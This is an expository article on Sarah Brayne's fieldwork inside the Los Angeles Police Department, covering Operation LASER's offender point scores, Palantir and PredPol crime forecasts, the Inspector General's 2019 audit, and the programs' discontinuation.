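# Sarah Brayne's Fieldwork on Data-Driven Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department

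## Brayne's fieldwork and the department she studied

Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and sending police accordingly. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted it around 2011, along with software that let officers search many databases at once. The sociologist Sarah Brayne observed the change from inside the department and described it mainly in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, and the book *Predict and Surveil* (2020).

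Brayne is an associate professor of sociology at Stanford. According to Stanford University's profile, *Sarah Brayne*, she has a BA from the University of British Columbia and a PhD from Princeton, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research. She was teaching at the University of Texas at Austin when the article and the book came out. In a podcast interview, Probable Causation's *Bonus Episode 7* (2021), she explained that she was first interested in mass incarceration, but many people were already working on it. She decided to study the police instead because people encounter them before going to prison.

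Before Brayne's fieldwork, sociologists of criminal justice had mostly studied the people under surveillance and how a stop, an arrest or a record affects their later lives. Brayne's own survey work had examined how people with police or prison records avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep files. Few researchers had studied the people conducting the surveillance. There were good ethnographies of police work, but even the recent ones described crime mapping and management by statistics, before forecasting software arrived. "I very deliberately wanted to flip the lens," Brayne said in The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021). She began her fieldwork in 2013, when she was a 27-year-old graduate student.

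### Why Los Angeles

The LAPD is the third-largest local police force in the United States. When Brayne's article appeared, it had 9,947 sworn officers and 2,947 civilian staff, and served nearly four million people across almost 500 square miles. She chose it because she thought it was ahead of other departments in using data, so its practices might show where they were heading.

Scandal was one reason the LAPD came to rely on data. In 1991 officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, and later in the decade the Rampart affair exposed misconduct in an anti-gang unit. Investigators looked into or charged more than 25 officers, and courts overturned over 100 criminal cases. The Department of Justice then put the LAPD under a consent decree, a binding court order that settles a case, from 2001 to 2009. The decree required a new data system, TEAMS II, to manage the risk posed by the department's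 employees. The LAPD was therefore estimating risk from data about its own officers before it scored residents. Brayne argues that the habit of sharing information and basing decisions on data outlasted the decree.

In 2011 the Supreme Court held that overcrowding in California's prisons violated prisoners' rights. The legislature responded with AB 109, which added to the local workload by moving the supervision of people released after non-violent, non-serious and non-sexual offenses from the state to county probation officers and local police. Los Angeles County received about 500 more such people each month, and local agencies wanted a way to sort them by risk.

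Federal money paid for much of the technology behind data-driven policing. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 committed over $17 billion to state and local governments for law enforcement, and departments found that data they had gathered for counterterrorism was also useful in everyday policing. A later federal program, the Smart Policing Initiative, funded more than 30 local agencies. In Los Angeles it supported Operation LASER, which ranked individuals by points and marked zones of gun crime for extra patrol. William Bratton, who had introduced the statistical management system CompStat to New York's police, became LAPD chief in 2002 and began exploring predictive policing with federal agencies in 2008.

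Palantir, founded in 2004 with some early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm, sold a platform that joins separate databases so users can search people, cars, addresses and events together. The region's intelligence center adopted it in 2009 and the LAPD in 2011. In 2012, the LAPD also began using PredPol, commercial software that forecasts which small areas are at risk of crime.

This leaves open whether the department bought the tools because they worked. Organizational sociologists explain such purchases in two ways: an organization adopts a tool to fill a gap it has noticed (the technical view) or because respectable organizations are expected to have one (the institutional view). Brayne's observations at surveillance industry conferences fit the institutional view better, because vendors there seemed to her to be creating demand. She had expected police to describe their needs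 and ask how a product could meet them. More often, a vendor demonstrated a product in another setting, usually a military one, and then asked whether the police would like something similar.

People inside the department gave her similar accounts. One information technology worker complained that commanders were "easily distracted by the latest and greatest shiny object," a remark quoted in The Intercept. Sam di Bella notes in *Book Review* (2020) that, according to the book, some precincts looked for new tools to spend leftover grant money. Brayne adds that once a grant has been absorbed into the operating budget, a department has reason to keep using the system, or to appear to, even if it does little about crime. She gives no count of sales that happened this way, though, and some of the demand came from officers themselves. Those who used Palantir praised the company for building what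 they asked for.

### Getting in, and what she did there

Brayne had no contacts in the LAPD. She started with a captain, reasoning that permission passes down a hierarchy, and at the end of that meeting asked for a ride-along. Each ride-along amounted to a seven- or eight-hour interview, and at the end she asked for the name of another person to contact, a method researchers call snowball sampling. In the first six weeks, she told Probable Causation, people ignored her emails and she did a lot of loitering around division offices. Officers feared that she was a journalist preparing an exposé. She stressed that she was a student and that nothing would be published for years, and in time people began inviting her to meetings and calling her after their shifts.

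For the article, she interviewed or observed 75 people, and followed up with 31 of them between one and five times to track how particular tools spread. They worked in patrol, investigation, crime analysis, and specialized units such as Robbery-Homicide, Fugitive Warrants and Air Support. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and shadowed analysts as they answered detectives' queries. Outside the department, she interviewed staff at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, at federal agencies in Washington, and at technology companies including Palantir and PredPol. She also interviewed people at the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, Southern California's "fusion center", one of 78 federally funded offices where local and federal agencies share intelligence. She used training manuals and industry literature to learn how the tools were supposed to work.

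Published figures for the study differ but can be reconciled. CNN (2017) reported more than 100 interviews, while the article is based on interviews with 75 people, 31 of whom Brayne interviewed more than once. That makes at least 106 sessions, which is probably what CNN was counting. The article gives the length of the fieldwork as two and a half years, di Bella dates it from 2013 to 2018, and Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2022, writes of five years. The latest dated events that Brayne reports in the article from inside the department took place in March 2015, which is consistent with two and a half years of fieldwork starting in 2013. Most likely, the article draws on that first, intensive period and the book adds later research up to 2018.

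Captains had a good deal of freedom in the early years, so the department's 21 geographic areas adopted new tools at different dates. One division in the San Fernando Valley began using PredPol in 2012, and nine more had joined by March 2015. The best feature of Brayne's design was that she could visit a division before and after it adopted a tool, and compare it with others that still had none. She could also ask the same people how their work had changed.

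This comparison falls well short of an experiment because enterprising captains volunteered first, and their divisions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Later adopters had mixed motives too. One captain told her he was beginning to feel pressure because he did not want to be the last to sign on. The comparison is good evidence of what people did differently once the software arrived, but much weaker evidence of how the software affected crime or the fairness of stops.

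Sworn officers tended to be more guarded than civilian employees. Someone in Fugitive Warrants might refuse to answer a question because it was "law enforcement sensitive", and a civilian in information technology would then answer it by naming the database he would search. During her fieldwork, Brayne checked her descriptions of the tools with officers, who mostly accepted them but sometimes disagreed about what the facts meant.

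### Five shifts

Brayne defines big data as information that is vast, arrives fast, comes from disparate institutions and is digital. She then examines how much police work changed once officers had it, and identifies five shifts, each a matter of degree.

| Shift | Earlier practice | Practice with the new tools | Degree of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Officers judge from experience who is dangerous | Points and a ranking supplement that judgment | Small |
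| Prediction | Police react to crimes and explain them | Police use data to forecast crime | Small |
| Alerts | An officer has to run a search | The system notifies the officer when a chosen person, car or address turns up in new data | Moderate |
| Who is in the data | People whom police have arrested or stopped | Also people who have had no contact with police | Fundamental |
| Merged databases | Separate searches in separate systems | One search across police, other public and commercial records | Fundamental |

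She rates the two shifts closest to the usual meaning of predictive policing as the smallest changes. Officers had always had views about who was dangerous and where crime happened, and the scores and forecasts largely put those views into numbers. Alerts were a moderate change. Police had long broadcast warnings about suspects, but a person in a dispatch center used to decide what to send out, and now an officer could set a standing request and receive automatic notifications. The large changes are in the underlying data. License plate readers record every passing car, and network diagrams include a suspect's relatives and housemates, so people can be in police records without ever having met an officer.

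In Brayne's account, these shifts together make police work more like intelligence work. Traditional law enforcement starts after a crime, and the police need probable cause before they search, while intelligence agencies gather information first and then look for suspicious patterns in it. Brayne concedes that this change began before big data, which in her view sped it up. Supreme Court decisions such as *Terry v. Ohio* and *Whren v. United States* had already made it easier for police to stop people on weak grounds.

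The degrees are Brayne's own judgment, since she had no scale to measure them, and at least one person she studied disputed an important one. A captain at the department's Real-Time Crime Analysis Center told her that people still needed some police contact to get into the system. When she brought up the plate readers, he called them an exception, but she took them as a sign of where things were going. Interviews probably couldn't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what share of the people in the databases had never dealt with police, and finding that out would require access to the records.

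### Limits and criticism

Fieldwork of this kind is good for learning what people do with a tool and what reasons they give, which a purchase contract would not show. By spending time in the department, Brayne learned that several years after the LAPD bought Palantir's platform, some divisions were not using it and, as CNN reported from her findings, some did not know what it was.

Brayne's fieldwork cannot show how common a practice is, because her sample grew by referral from a captain, in a department she had picked for being unusual. Officers also knew she was there, and the podcast directory fyyd describes another interview in which she discussed how her gender and her standing as a possible "pencil geek" affected how they treated her. She did not follow cases past arrest. Her article cites evaluations of whether the tools reduced crime, but the tools' own designers co-wrote those evaluations,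 and she notes that outsiders had yet to test the tools.

Reviewers have mostly admired Brayne's access to the department. Stephen Galoob, in *Nightmarish Implements* (2021), calls the book "the best on-the-ground account of how technology influences policing." Brayne warns of parallel construction, in which police build a second, lawful-looking trail of evidence to hide how an investigation began. She shows that the new systems make this easier, but Galoob notes that future research must establish whether it happens. Karolina La Fors, in *Predict and surveil*, thinks the claim that algorithms devalue officers' skills also needs more research. She would have liked the book to draw more on the philosophy of technology and on empirically minded legal scholarship.

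The most serious objection is from an unnamed reviewer on the Social Science Research Council's page *Predict and Surveil*, who finds too little evidence that big data policing's harms outweigh the failings of the policing that came before it. This seems right as far as the fieldwork goes. Brayne describes a convincing mechanism, in which a stop raises a person's score and the higher score makes another stop more likely, but she did not measure whether people fared worse under it than under officers' unaided hunches. Her own framework makes it harder to prove that they did, since she calls the point system "not dramatically different from its discretionary predecessor."

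She has not answered that reviewer directly, but she discussed the issue on Probable Causation. She said that better information could in theory make officers rely less on stereotypes, but that she "was not able to see that play out in practice." In the book she argues that police should have to justify a surveillance tool independently before they deploy it widely. Jotwell's reviewer notes that she also found many uses of technologies such as plate readers "plainly useful", and that she regards measuring the efficacy of modern policing as complicated.

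Jamie Garcia, an organizer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against the department's surveillance, had a different complaint. Garcia found the research helpful for uncovering what the LAPD was doing. "But then what?" she asked The Intercept, objecting that academics take such knowledge back to the university and discuss it among themselves. Brayne replied that nobody can hold an organization accountable without knowing what it does.

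In 2021 Brayne said that she wanted to follow digital evidence into plea bargaining and sentencing, and to compare how hospitals and schools use similar software. Her Stanford University profile lists a current project on aging, health and mortality among people involved in the criminal legal system. It mentions no further research at the LAPD, so her account still describes the department as it was between 2013 and 2018.

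## Operation LASER's offender scores and why the LAPD dropped them

Operation LASER (Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration) began in September 2011 in Newton, an area of about 150,000 people with 44 active gangs and the third-highest number of gun crimes in the city. LAPD staff designed it with a research firm, Justice and Security Strategies. Its designers compared the program to laser surgery, with violent repeat offenders as the tumors. The program had two parts, patrol zones and offender points. Brayne studied the points more closely, and they drew the most criticism.

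### The points and the list

In each area, a small team of officers and analysts read the day's arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards. Officers use these cards to record the details and companions of people they stop or speak to. When a name seemed relevant to violent or gun crime, the team did a "work-up", checking the person's history in police databases and adding up points. The designers described the original five-item scoring rule in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, and the LAPD changed two of the items in 2017.

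| Item | Original rule | Rule from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 points | 5 points |
| Parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Guns | 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 points for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 points for any violent crime on record | 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| Police contact | 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the last two years | Unchanged |

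Under the original rule, a person could get at most 20 points from the first four items, however long their record. After 2017, the points for guns and violence had no limit, and the highest total in the department's database was 101. An arrest earned points even without a conviction. The Office of the Inspector General reviews the LAPD for the Los Angeles Police Commission, the department's civilian oversight board. Its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) noted that analysts had no written guidance on arrests that prosecutors had rejected, or on what made someone a gang member.

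The 12 highest scorers became the area's "chronic offenders". From 2017, each area also kept five to ten backup names to replace anyone who went into custody. Because the list ranked people against others in the same area, even an area with little violence had to list 12.

Analysts then used Palantir's platform to produce a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles, gang ties and recent police contacts. Officers could open the bulletins on their patrol car computers. The City Attorney approved wording stating that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that officers could not use the bulletin alone to detain or arrest anyone. Commanders assigned each chronic offender to a unit. The unit could send a letter, check for warrants, visit the person's home or check compliance with parole, and it had to report back every two weeks.

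### What Brayne saw officers do

Officers could easily find a separate legal reason to stop someone with a high score. Brayne watched officers use the points in a low-income division with a long history of high crime. When she asked one of them why he stopped people with high scores, he gave the examples of jaywalking one day and a missing turn signal the next. "So that's two points," he said. He could also ask a man on foot whether he would talk, and fill in a card from the answers. From the cards, he learned who was active on the street, even if they were not committing a crime. Another officer explained that because every contact added a point, it was worth filling in a card on the same man daily instead of waiting two weeks.

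Undercover units watched some of the highest scorers every day. They might catch one committing a crime, or an officer might greet one by name so that he realized the police knew him. Brayne calls this stratified surveillance, which means watching people more closely the higher their risk score. One officer told her that ideally they would put an officer on every person on the list, but the division lacked the staff, so it used the scores to decide who got the most attention.

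The points also offered legal protection. When Brayne asked why the division had adopted them, an officer mentioned federal rules against targeting people by race and said his colleagues did not want to appear to be compiling records on gang associates. Others gave similar answers. With a score, the division could justify watching a particular man without mentioning race.

The Inspector General's staff later found something similar when they visited eight areas. Five of the areas selected people based on officers' informal suggestions. Three of those five calculated a person's points only after selecting them, so that they could enter them in the database, and the other two did not use points at all.

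### Testing the feedback loop

Brayne calls the cycle of stops and rising scores a feedback loop, in which police activity produces data that justify more of the same activity.

Under the original rule, a man on probation with a prior handgun arrest would have 10 points. If officers stopped him 12 times in two years and every stop counted, he would have 22. A gang member on parole with a handgun arrest and a violent crime on his record, but no recent stops, would have 20. The first man would rank higher, even though the police may have learned nothing new about him from the stops.

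Contacts determined the order at the top of Newton's first list. The designers reported that the highest scorer had 31 points and that all of the top ten had more than 25. A person could get at most 20 points from the other four items, so the highest scorer had at least 11 contact points and the rest of the top ten had at least six each.

Minor stops could add those points only if they counted as "quality police contacts", a term that none of the documents the LAPD gave the Inspector General defined. Brayne's officer took it to mean every contact. LAPD staff told the Inspector General that it meant only field interview cards describing an incident that involved a gun. If the staff were right, 12 stops for jaywalking would add no points, so the man in the example would stay at 10 and the loop would not start.

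Analysts probably differed in which contacts they counted. The Inspector General found several people with between 20 and 45 recorded contacts. Forty-five gun-related interviews in two years would mean one every 16 days, which is hard to believe of someone who stayed out of custody, so some analysts were probably counting ordinary stops. But most of the people with detailed scores had fewer than five points from contacts, less than gang membership alone added. For them, stops could have changed a close ranking but made up little of the score.

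The two-year limit also restricted how far the loop could raise a score. If officers stopped a man six times a year, his contact points leveled off at 12 and rose further only if officers stopped him more often. The limit also gave people a way off the list, at least in principle. Brayne said in The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* that the police could remove someone who had gone two years without contact. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept (2018), adding that he did not think the system was ideal.

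As WOSU (2018) reported, police contacts are more likely where there are already more patrols, so two men who behaved identically could have different chances of getting off the list. Craig Uchida, who led the research firm, recalled that officers in the original LASER area were stopping about 100 people a day, according to The Appeal.

### The Inspector General's audit

The audit arose from a special Police Commission hearing on July 24, 2018. The Inspector General, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the department gave presentations. On August 14 the commissioners ordered a review of LASER, along with PredPol and a public opinion survey tool.

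The Inspector General's staff read the department's protocols, interviewed personnel in eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years, and analyzed the database of chronic offenders. They also checked the records of 101 people listed as active, chosen for having the highest or lowest scores in their areas. The office published its findings on March 12, 2019.

The database held 637 people, 112 of them with zero points, apparently because some areas had chosen people without scoring them. Only 255 had scores broken down by item. Of those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrests for a gun crime. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* applied the second figure to the whole list, reporting that nearly half the people on it had never been arrested for a gun-related crime.

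The data don't fully support that claim. The Inspector General's staff estimated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five. But under the 2017 rule, arrests more than two years old earned no points, and under the original rule, a man with several violent crimes got the same 5 points as a man with one, so some people on the list probably had worse histories than the 44% figure implies.

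The evidence of poor administration is stronger. The 101 records included people who were already in custody, people whose arrests were all for nonviolent crimes, and scores that looked too high or too low. The department could not produce bulletins for 42 of the 101. The program was meant to target gun violence, but three of the eight areas the staff visited listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes.

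Safeguards on stops were weak too. According to one LAPD document, officers who saw a chronic offender could stop him, interview him and let him go, which should be legal "in many situations". The Inspector General objected that every stop needs a legal justification. In one area, the bulletins advised officers to stop the person, and later versions advised them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". This is the best evidence for the other half of Brayne's loop, in which being on the list leads to more stops.

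For most people on the list, however, the database recorded little follow-up. It contained 2,250 updates, and almost 30% of the people had none. About a fifth of the updates described compliance checks and other attempts to make contact, and officers could not find the person in about 70% of these. Attempts at covert surveillance made up another 9% and failed about as often. Traffic and pedestrian stops made up 14%, but the staff usually could not tell whether LASER had prompted them. The staff linked one misconduct complaint and one lower-level use of force to the program.

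These figures are evidence that a high score did not usually lead to constant stops, but they are not conclusive for the years of Brayne's fieldwork. The LAPD created the database in 2017 and did not transfer all the earlier records. An officer who read a bulletin and later stopped the man named in it for jaywalking might also not have logged the stop as part of LASER.

The Inspector General compared the race of active chronic offenders with that of people the LAPD had arrested for homicide, rape, robbery or aggravated assault.

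| Group | Active chronic offenders | Violent-crime arrests, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

The figures in the two columns are close, so the list does not seem to have added much to any disparity already present in the arrests. Critics reject arrests as a baseline because the police themselves make them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition puts Black residents at 9% of the city's population, which would make their share of the list more than three times their share of the population.

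Brayne gives several reasons why police data can mislead. Officers see more of the crime that happens in public, people who distrust the police report less of it, and police concentrate on Black communities out of proportion to rates of drug use and crime. Her source for the last point is a study of drug possession arrests, where officers have a lot of choice about whom to pursue. Robbery and homicide cases are more likely to start with a victim, so arrests for violent crime are probably a better guide than drug arrests, though still imperfect. Population is also a poor benchmark because violence is not evenly spread across the city. The Inspector General did not test whether Black, Latino and white residents with similar histories were equally likely to end up on the list, which would have been a fairer comparison.

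### The zones and the fall in crime

Analysts drew the zones as boxes on a map around clusters of gun crime, and officers were encouraged to spend time there between calls. The LAPD calls the time that police vehicles spend in a targeted area "dosage". It recorded 138,498 hours of dosage in 2018, but 51% came from vehicles not in service. The department argued that even an empty parked police car deters crime. But three of the zones included a police facility, and cars parked in those zones may have accounted for as much as a third of the citywide total.

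Officers spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each of the 40 zones, excluding out-of-service hours. Only about half an hour of that went to activity they had started themselves, such as stops and extra patrol. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them.

The designers' own evaluation was much more favorable. Swatt (2013), who worked for the firm that helped design the program, reported in the slides *Operation LASER* that Newton had 16 homicides in 2012, down 56% from the year before. For the fuller evaluation, the team compared monthly crime in Newton and 18 other divisions from January 2006 to June 2012. Violent crime, homicide and robbery fell faster in Newton after LASER began than the earlier trend predicted, and the team did not see the same pattern in the other divisions.

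This is better evidence than the drop in homicides alone because it accounts for the fall in crime already under way in Newton. But the team had only ten months of data after the launch, and the fall in gun crime, the program's main target, was not statistically significant. The team also couldn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the directed patrols and cameras Newton got at the same time. The Bureau of Justice Assistance document also reports that police had arrested 87 of the first 124 chronic offenders by August 2012, but the team had no comparison group, and people with such records were likely to be arrested anyway.

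The Inspector General knew of no later study of Newton or any other area that adopted LASER, although the program had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by 2018. By the time of the audit, Newton could produce only four bulletins, and its staff said they had given none to officers.

### How the program ended

In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on LAPD documents, a survey and focus groups. The coalition accused the department of running a "racist feedback loop", in which biased stops produced data that sent officers back to the same people. It also argued that LASER's medical language treated whole neighborhoods as diseased, and that the data made old discriminatory practices look neutral.

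The survey was the weakest part of the case. The Intercept reported that 76% of the 300 respondents had never been stopped by the police, and that 2%, or about six people, said they were stopped at least 11 times a week. The documents, which the coalition had sued for under the state's public records law, were more useful because they revealed the 2017 scoring rule. According to Community Resource Hub's page on the report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the coalition wanted to abolish policing and was not asking for more oversight. Even so, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, it asked the Inspector General for a review.

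The LAPD suspended the offender lists and the database in August 2018, soon after the hearing. The public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). In the meantime the department was working on a replacement that would include only people with a history of serious violent crime and offer a way to appeal. It would also drop the points for gang membership and police contacts, so a stop could no longer directly raise a person's score.

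The department never introduced this version. In a memo on April 5, 2019, Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners that officers would stop using the chronic offender bulletins. At a commission meeting on April 9, he defended data-driven policing, crediting it with the lowest crime rates in years and stressing that the algorithms did not use race. The next day he and other leaders ended the rest of LASER, including the zones.

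The LAPD's official reason for dropping the scores was bad data. "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," its chief spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. Moore had also written that the LAPD would not keep programs that failed to produce results. In a television interview reproduced in the Los Angeles Community Action Network's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, he mentioned concerns about whether the work "truly was fair or unbiased", but did not say the scores had been biased. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith saw the decision as recognition of a loss of public trust.

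Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* reports that, instead of using the lists, officers were to rely more on descriptions of suspects in reported crimes and focus on people who had recently been released from custody or had committed similar crimes before. Many people on the old lists would have fit one of those categories, so they could expect the police to stay interested in them even without a score.

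## PredPol's crime forecasts, their end, and Brayne's part in the debate

The LAPD kept PredPol for a year after it ended Operation LASER. PredPol forecast where crimes would happen and used no data about specific individuals. Critics feared that it would still send officers back to the same neighborhoods, and many officers thought they didn't need it.

### How the forecasts worked

PredPol relied on the near-repeat model, which holds that after a crime, the area immediately around it is at higher risk of another. The Intercept reported in 2018 that PredPol's developers adapted the method from models of earthquake aftershocks. Such models give each place a background rate of events, and each new event temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. A street with a long history of car break-ins would rank high on most days, while a quiet street could rank high briefly after a single theft.

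The software used the type, place and time of each past crime. According to the Inspector General, it analyzed ten years of records, and by 2019 the LAPD used it only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles. Each day it produced maps for two 12-hour periods, with red boxes marking the places at highest risk. Each box was 500 feet on a side, or nearly six acres.

Sources disagree on when the LAPD started using PredPol. The Inspector General says the department first deployed it in the Foothill area in 2011, and BuzzFeed News dates the contract to the same year. Brayne says a division in the San Fernando Valley started using it in 2012. Foothill belongs to the department's Valley Bureau, so both dates may refer to the same place, with a trial in 2011 and regular use from 2012.

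Police were already sending patrols to small high-crime areas before PredPol. Researchers in the 1990s found that extra policing of these "hot spots" reduced crime without necessarily pushing it elsewhere (The Markup, 2021). PredPol's selling point was that its software could choose the areas better than the department's own analysts and update its choices daily.

### What officers did with the boxes

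Officers received the boxes on paper at the start of a shift. On Brayne's first ride-along, an officer explained that the laptops in patrol cars had trouble loading even standard web browsers, according to The Intercept. Supervisors encouraged patrols to visit the boxes between calls, and officers used their car computers to record how many minutes they spent there. Officers decided how long to stay and what to do.

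One supervisor liked the forecasts because he thought people overreacted to small numbers. Crime had fallen so far, he told Brayne, that three or four offenses now counted as a cluster, down from 10 or 12. He said a human analyst would rush to respond to such a cluster without being able to "sort out what's noise".

Most patrol officers were less impressed. "I already know where the crime's at," a sergeant told Brayne on a ride-along, and most of the others said something similar. A captain said that when officers told him they had worked an area for ten years and could have named the same intersection, he usually asked why there was still crime there if they knew so much. That is a fair criticism of the officers, but it doesn't show that the software is useful. If a forecast only confirms what officers know, the department still has to work out what to do about crime in those places. The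 Intercept reports that some officers gave a captain a Ouija board to tease him about how much he trusted the software.

The boxes did change where some officers drove. A sergeant returning from the station with Brayne went to see what was going on in one because its location seemed odd to him, as he did not know the area to be high in crime. In such cases, officers followed the forecast instead of their own knowledge, at least for one trip.

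Brayne thinks officers resisted partly because they feared deskilling, meaning that the software would devalue what they had learned on the street and reduce their autonomy. Officers also worried about being watched themselves. Every patrol unit had an automatic vehicle locator that could report its position every five seconds, but union representatives objected and the department left the locators off. Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in his location by hand when he reached a crime scene. The department turned the locators on in Central Bureau, one of its four regional bureaus, in March 2015 after long negotiations.

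In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), Brayne and Angèle Christin compared the police with a criminal court where Christin had done fieldwork. In both places, people resented predictive algorithms because they feared deskilling and closer supervision by managers. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that with these technologies, discretion remains but moves to less visible parts of an organization, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. With PredPol, for example, a captain could see which boxes the software had chosen, but while the locators were off, he had to take officers' word for how long they had spent in them.

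### Biased crime records

Brayne's main concern about place forecasts was the data. Police records omit many crimes. According to estimates Brayne cites, the share that goes unreported ranges from under 17% to over 68%, depending on the offense. The gaps are also not random, since people's trust in the police affects what they report.

These gaps could cause two problems. Suppose burglary is equally common in two neighborhoods, but residents of one report nearly all of it and residents of the other report half. The software would send more patrols to the first, and the second would get less protection than it needed. For crimes that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug offenses, patrols generate records that then attract more patrols, which is another version of the feedback loop. Brayne adds that the resulting forecasts look impartial because nobody can see the human decisions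 behind the records. In *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, a feature from her former university, the University of Texas at Austin, she compares such algorithms to a Trojan horse.

She also acknowledges in a note to her article that forecasts are most accurate and least biased for crimes with high reporting rates, such as car theft. Owners usually report a stolen car, and a patrol passing through a box does not produce more such reports. Since the LAPD was using PredPol only for vehicle crimes by 2019, the feedback loop was probably much weaker than it would have been with drug crimes. This reasoning is weaker for theft from cars, because someone whose bag is stolen has less reason to call the police than someone whose car is stolen.

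Even an accurate forecast could lead to bad stops. One captain worried that some officer would eventually decide that "everybody in the box is open season", and stressed that this was not the case. Brayne is concerned that officers can combine a forecast with little information about a person to reach reasonable suspicion, the legal standard for a stop. She cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who wants courts to demand more detail from police who rely on big data.

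### The developers' trials

PredPol's developers ran an experiment in three LAPD areas (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) and two districts of Kent, England. They compared the algorithm's forecasts with those of crime analysts, who worked mainly from crime maps and CompStat. In Los Angeles, the forecasts covered vehicle theft, burglary from vehicles and other burglary.

According to the Inspector General's summary, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the algorithm chose. Patrols using its boxes reduced crime by 7.4% from the expected level, twice the reduction achieved with the analysts' boxes. The software therefore improved on the existing method by just under four percentage points, about half the headline figure.

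A randomized trial is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for LASER, but, as Brayne points out, the authors included PredPol's co-founders and stockholders, who had a financial interest in the result. The Inspector General recommended that the LAPD look for independent evaluations of all its data-driven programs.

In 2018 the researchers published a follow-up on arrests from the same experiment. There were more arrests in the predicted locations, which they attributed to higher crime there. The proportion of minority arrestees showed no statistically significant difference between PredPol and the analysts' maps. This is evidence that PredPol did not skew arrests more than the maps did, but it doesn't show that either method was fair. The analysts worked from police records too, so any bias in those records would affect both sides of the comparison. The study also didn't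 cover stops that end without an arrest, which are the focus of much of the worry about predictive policing.

The Markup later analyzed PredPol's predictions by neighborhood and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income areas. Residents there would therefore receive more of any extra policing. The analysis does not identify the cause, which could be more crime, fuller recording of crime, or both.

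### What patrols did in January 2019

The best evidence of how PredPol was ordinarily used, outside the experimental trials, is the Inspector General's analysis of vehicle locator data for January 2019. Patrols made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, and most of the visits were very short.

| Length of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
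| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so in most cases officers were probably just driving through. The visits totaled about 1,293 hours, or roughly two hours a day for each of the department's 21 areas. Even that is probably too high, because the two boxes with the most recorded time both contained LAPD facilities, and one of those boxes had 458 visits. The locators also recorded five visits of over ten hours, but logs showed that the officers had been working elsewhere in the surrounding area.

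The Inspector General also compared two systems for tracking dosage in the boxes. PredPol's system used the locators, while the department's main dashboard, on Palantir's platform, relied on officers to enter one code on arriving and another on leaving. For 2018, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and PredPol's system showed 901. But in Harbor, the dashboard showed 9 hours and PredPol's system showed 373.

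These discrepancies made it impossible to tell whether the patrols worked. The dashboard showed a 41% rise in dosage between 2017 and 2018 and a 3% fall in vehicle crime, but the Inspector General's staff did not trust the hours enough to continue the analysis. The union's resistance to the locators probably made the problem worse, because for years the department had only officers' own entries to rely on.

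The short visits weaken the case for PredPol's benefits. A car that passes through a six-acre box in 30 seconds may deter a thief who sees it, but there is little reason to expect the trial's 7.4% reduction from such visits unless patrols during the trial were equally brief.

They also make the worst fears about PredPol less plausible, since officers had no time to stop anyone on most visits. The busiest boxes were in business areas or at police facilities, and officers visited two-thirds of the boxes ten times or fewer during the month. These visits were much less intrusive than the helicopter patrols Brayne observed. According to The Intercept, police in one division had decided that 51 flights a week would reduce crime, and they often flew 80 to 90.

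The locator data do not rule out some harm. Because the boxes moved daily, ten visits in a month could all have fallen on the same day. More than 1,300 visits lasted over ten minutes, long enough for a stop, and the staff could not tell which of these PredPol had prompted. A critic quoted by MuckRock complained that the audit had not accounted for the harm to the people and communities targeted.

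### How the LAPD dropped PredPol

After the audit, the department wanted to fix the data and keep the software. At the April 2019 commission meeting, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the LAPD could not suspend its location-based tools until someone had evaluated them, Courthouse News reported. Chief Michel Moore answered that eliminating PredPol completely would put officers at a disadvantage.

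The commission took up the issue again on October 15, 2019, and left PredPol in place. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition accused the commissioners of ignoring hundreds of residents and more than 450 academics who had called for an end to its use. The academics also questioned the ethics and merits of research by Jeff Brantingham, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who co-created PredPol. Khan, a campaign coordinator with the coalition, wrote that other police departments had dropped PredPol and that leaders of the LAPD's union had mocked predictive policing.

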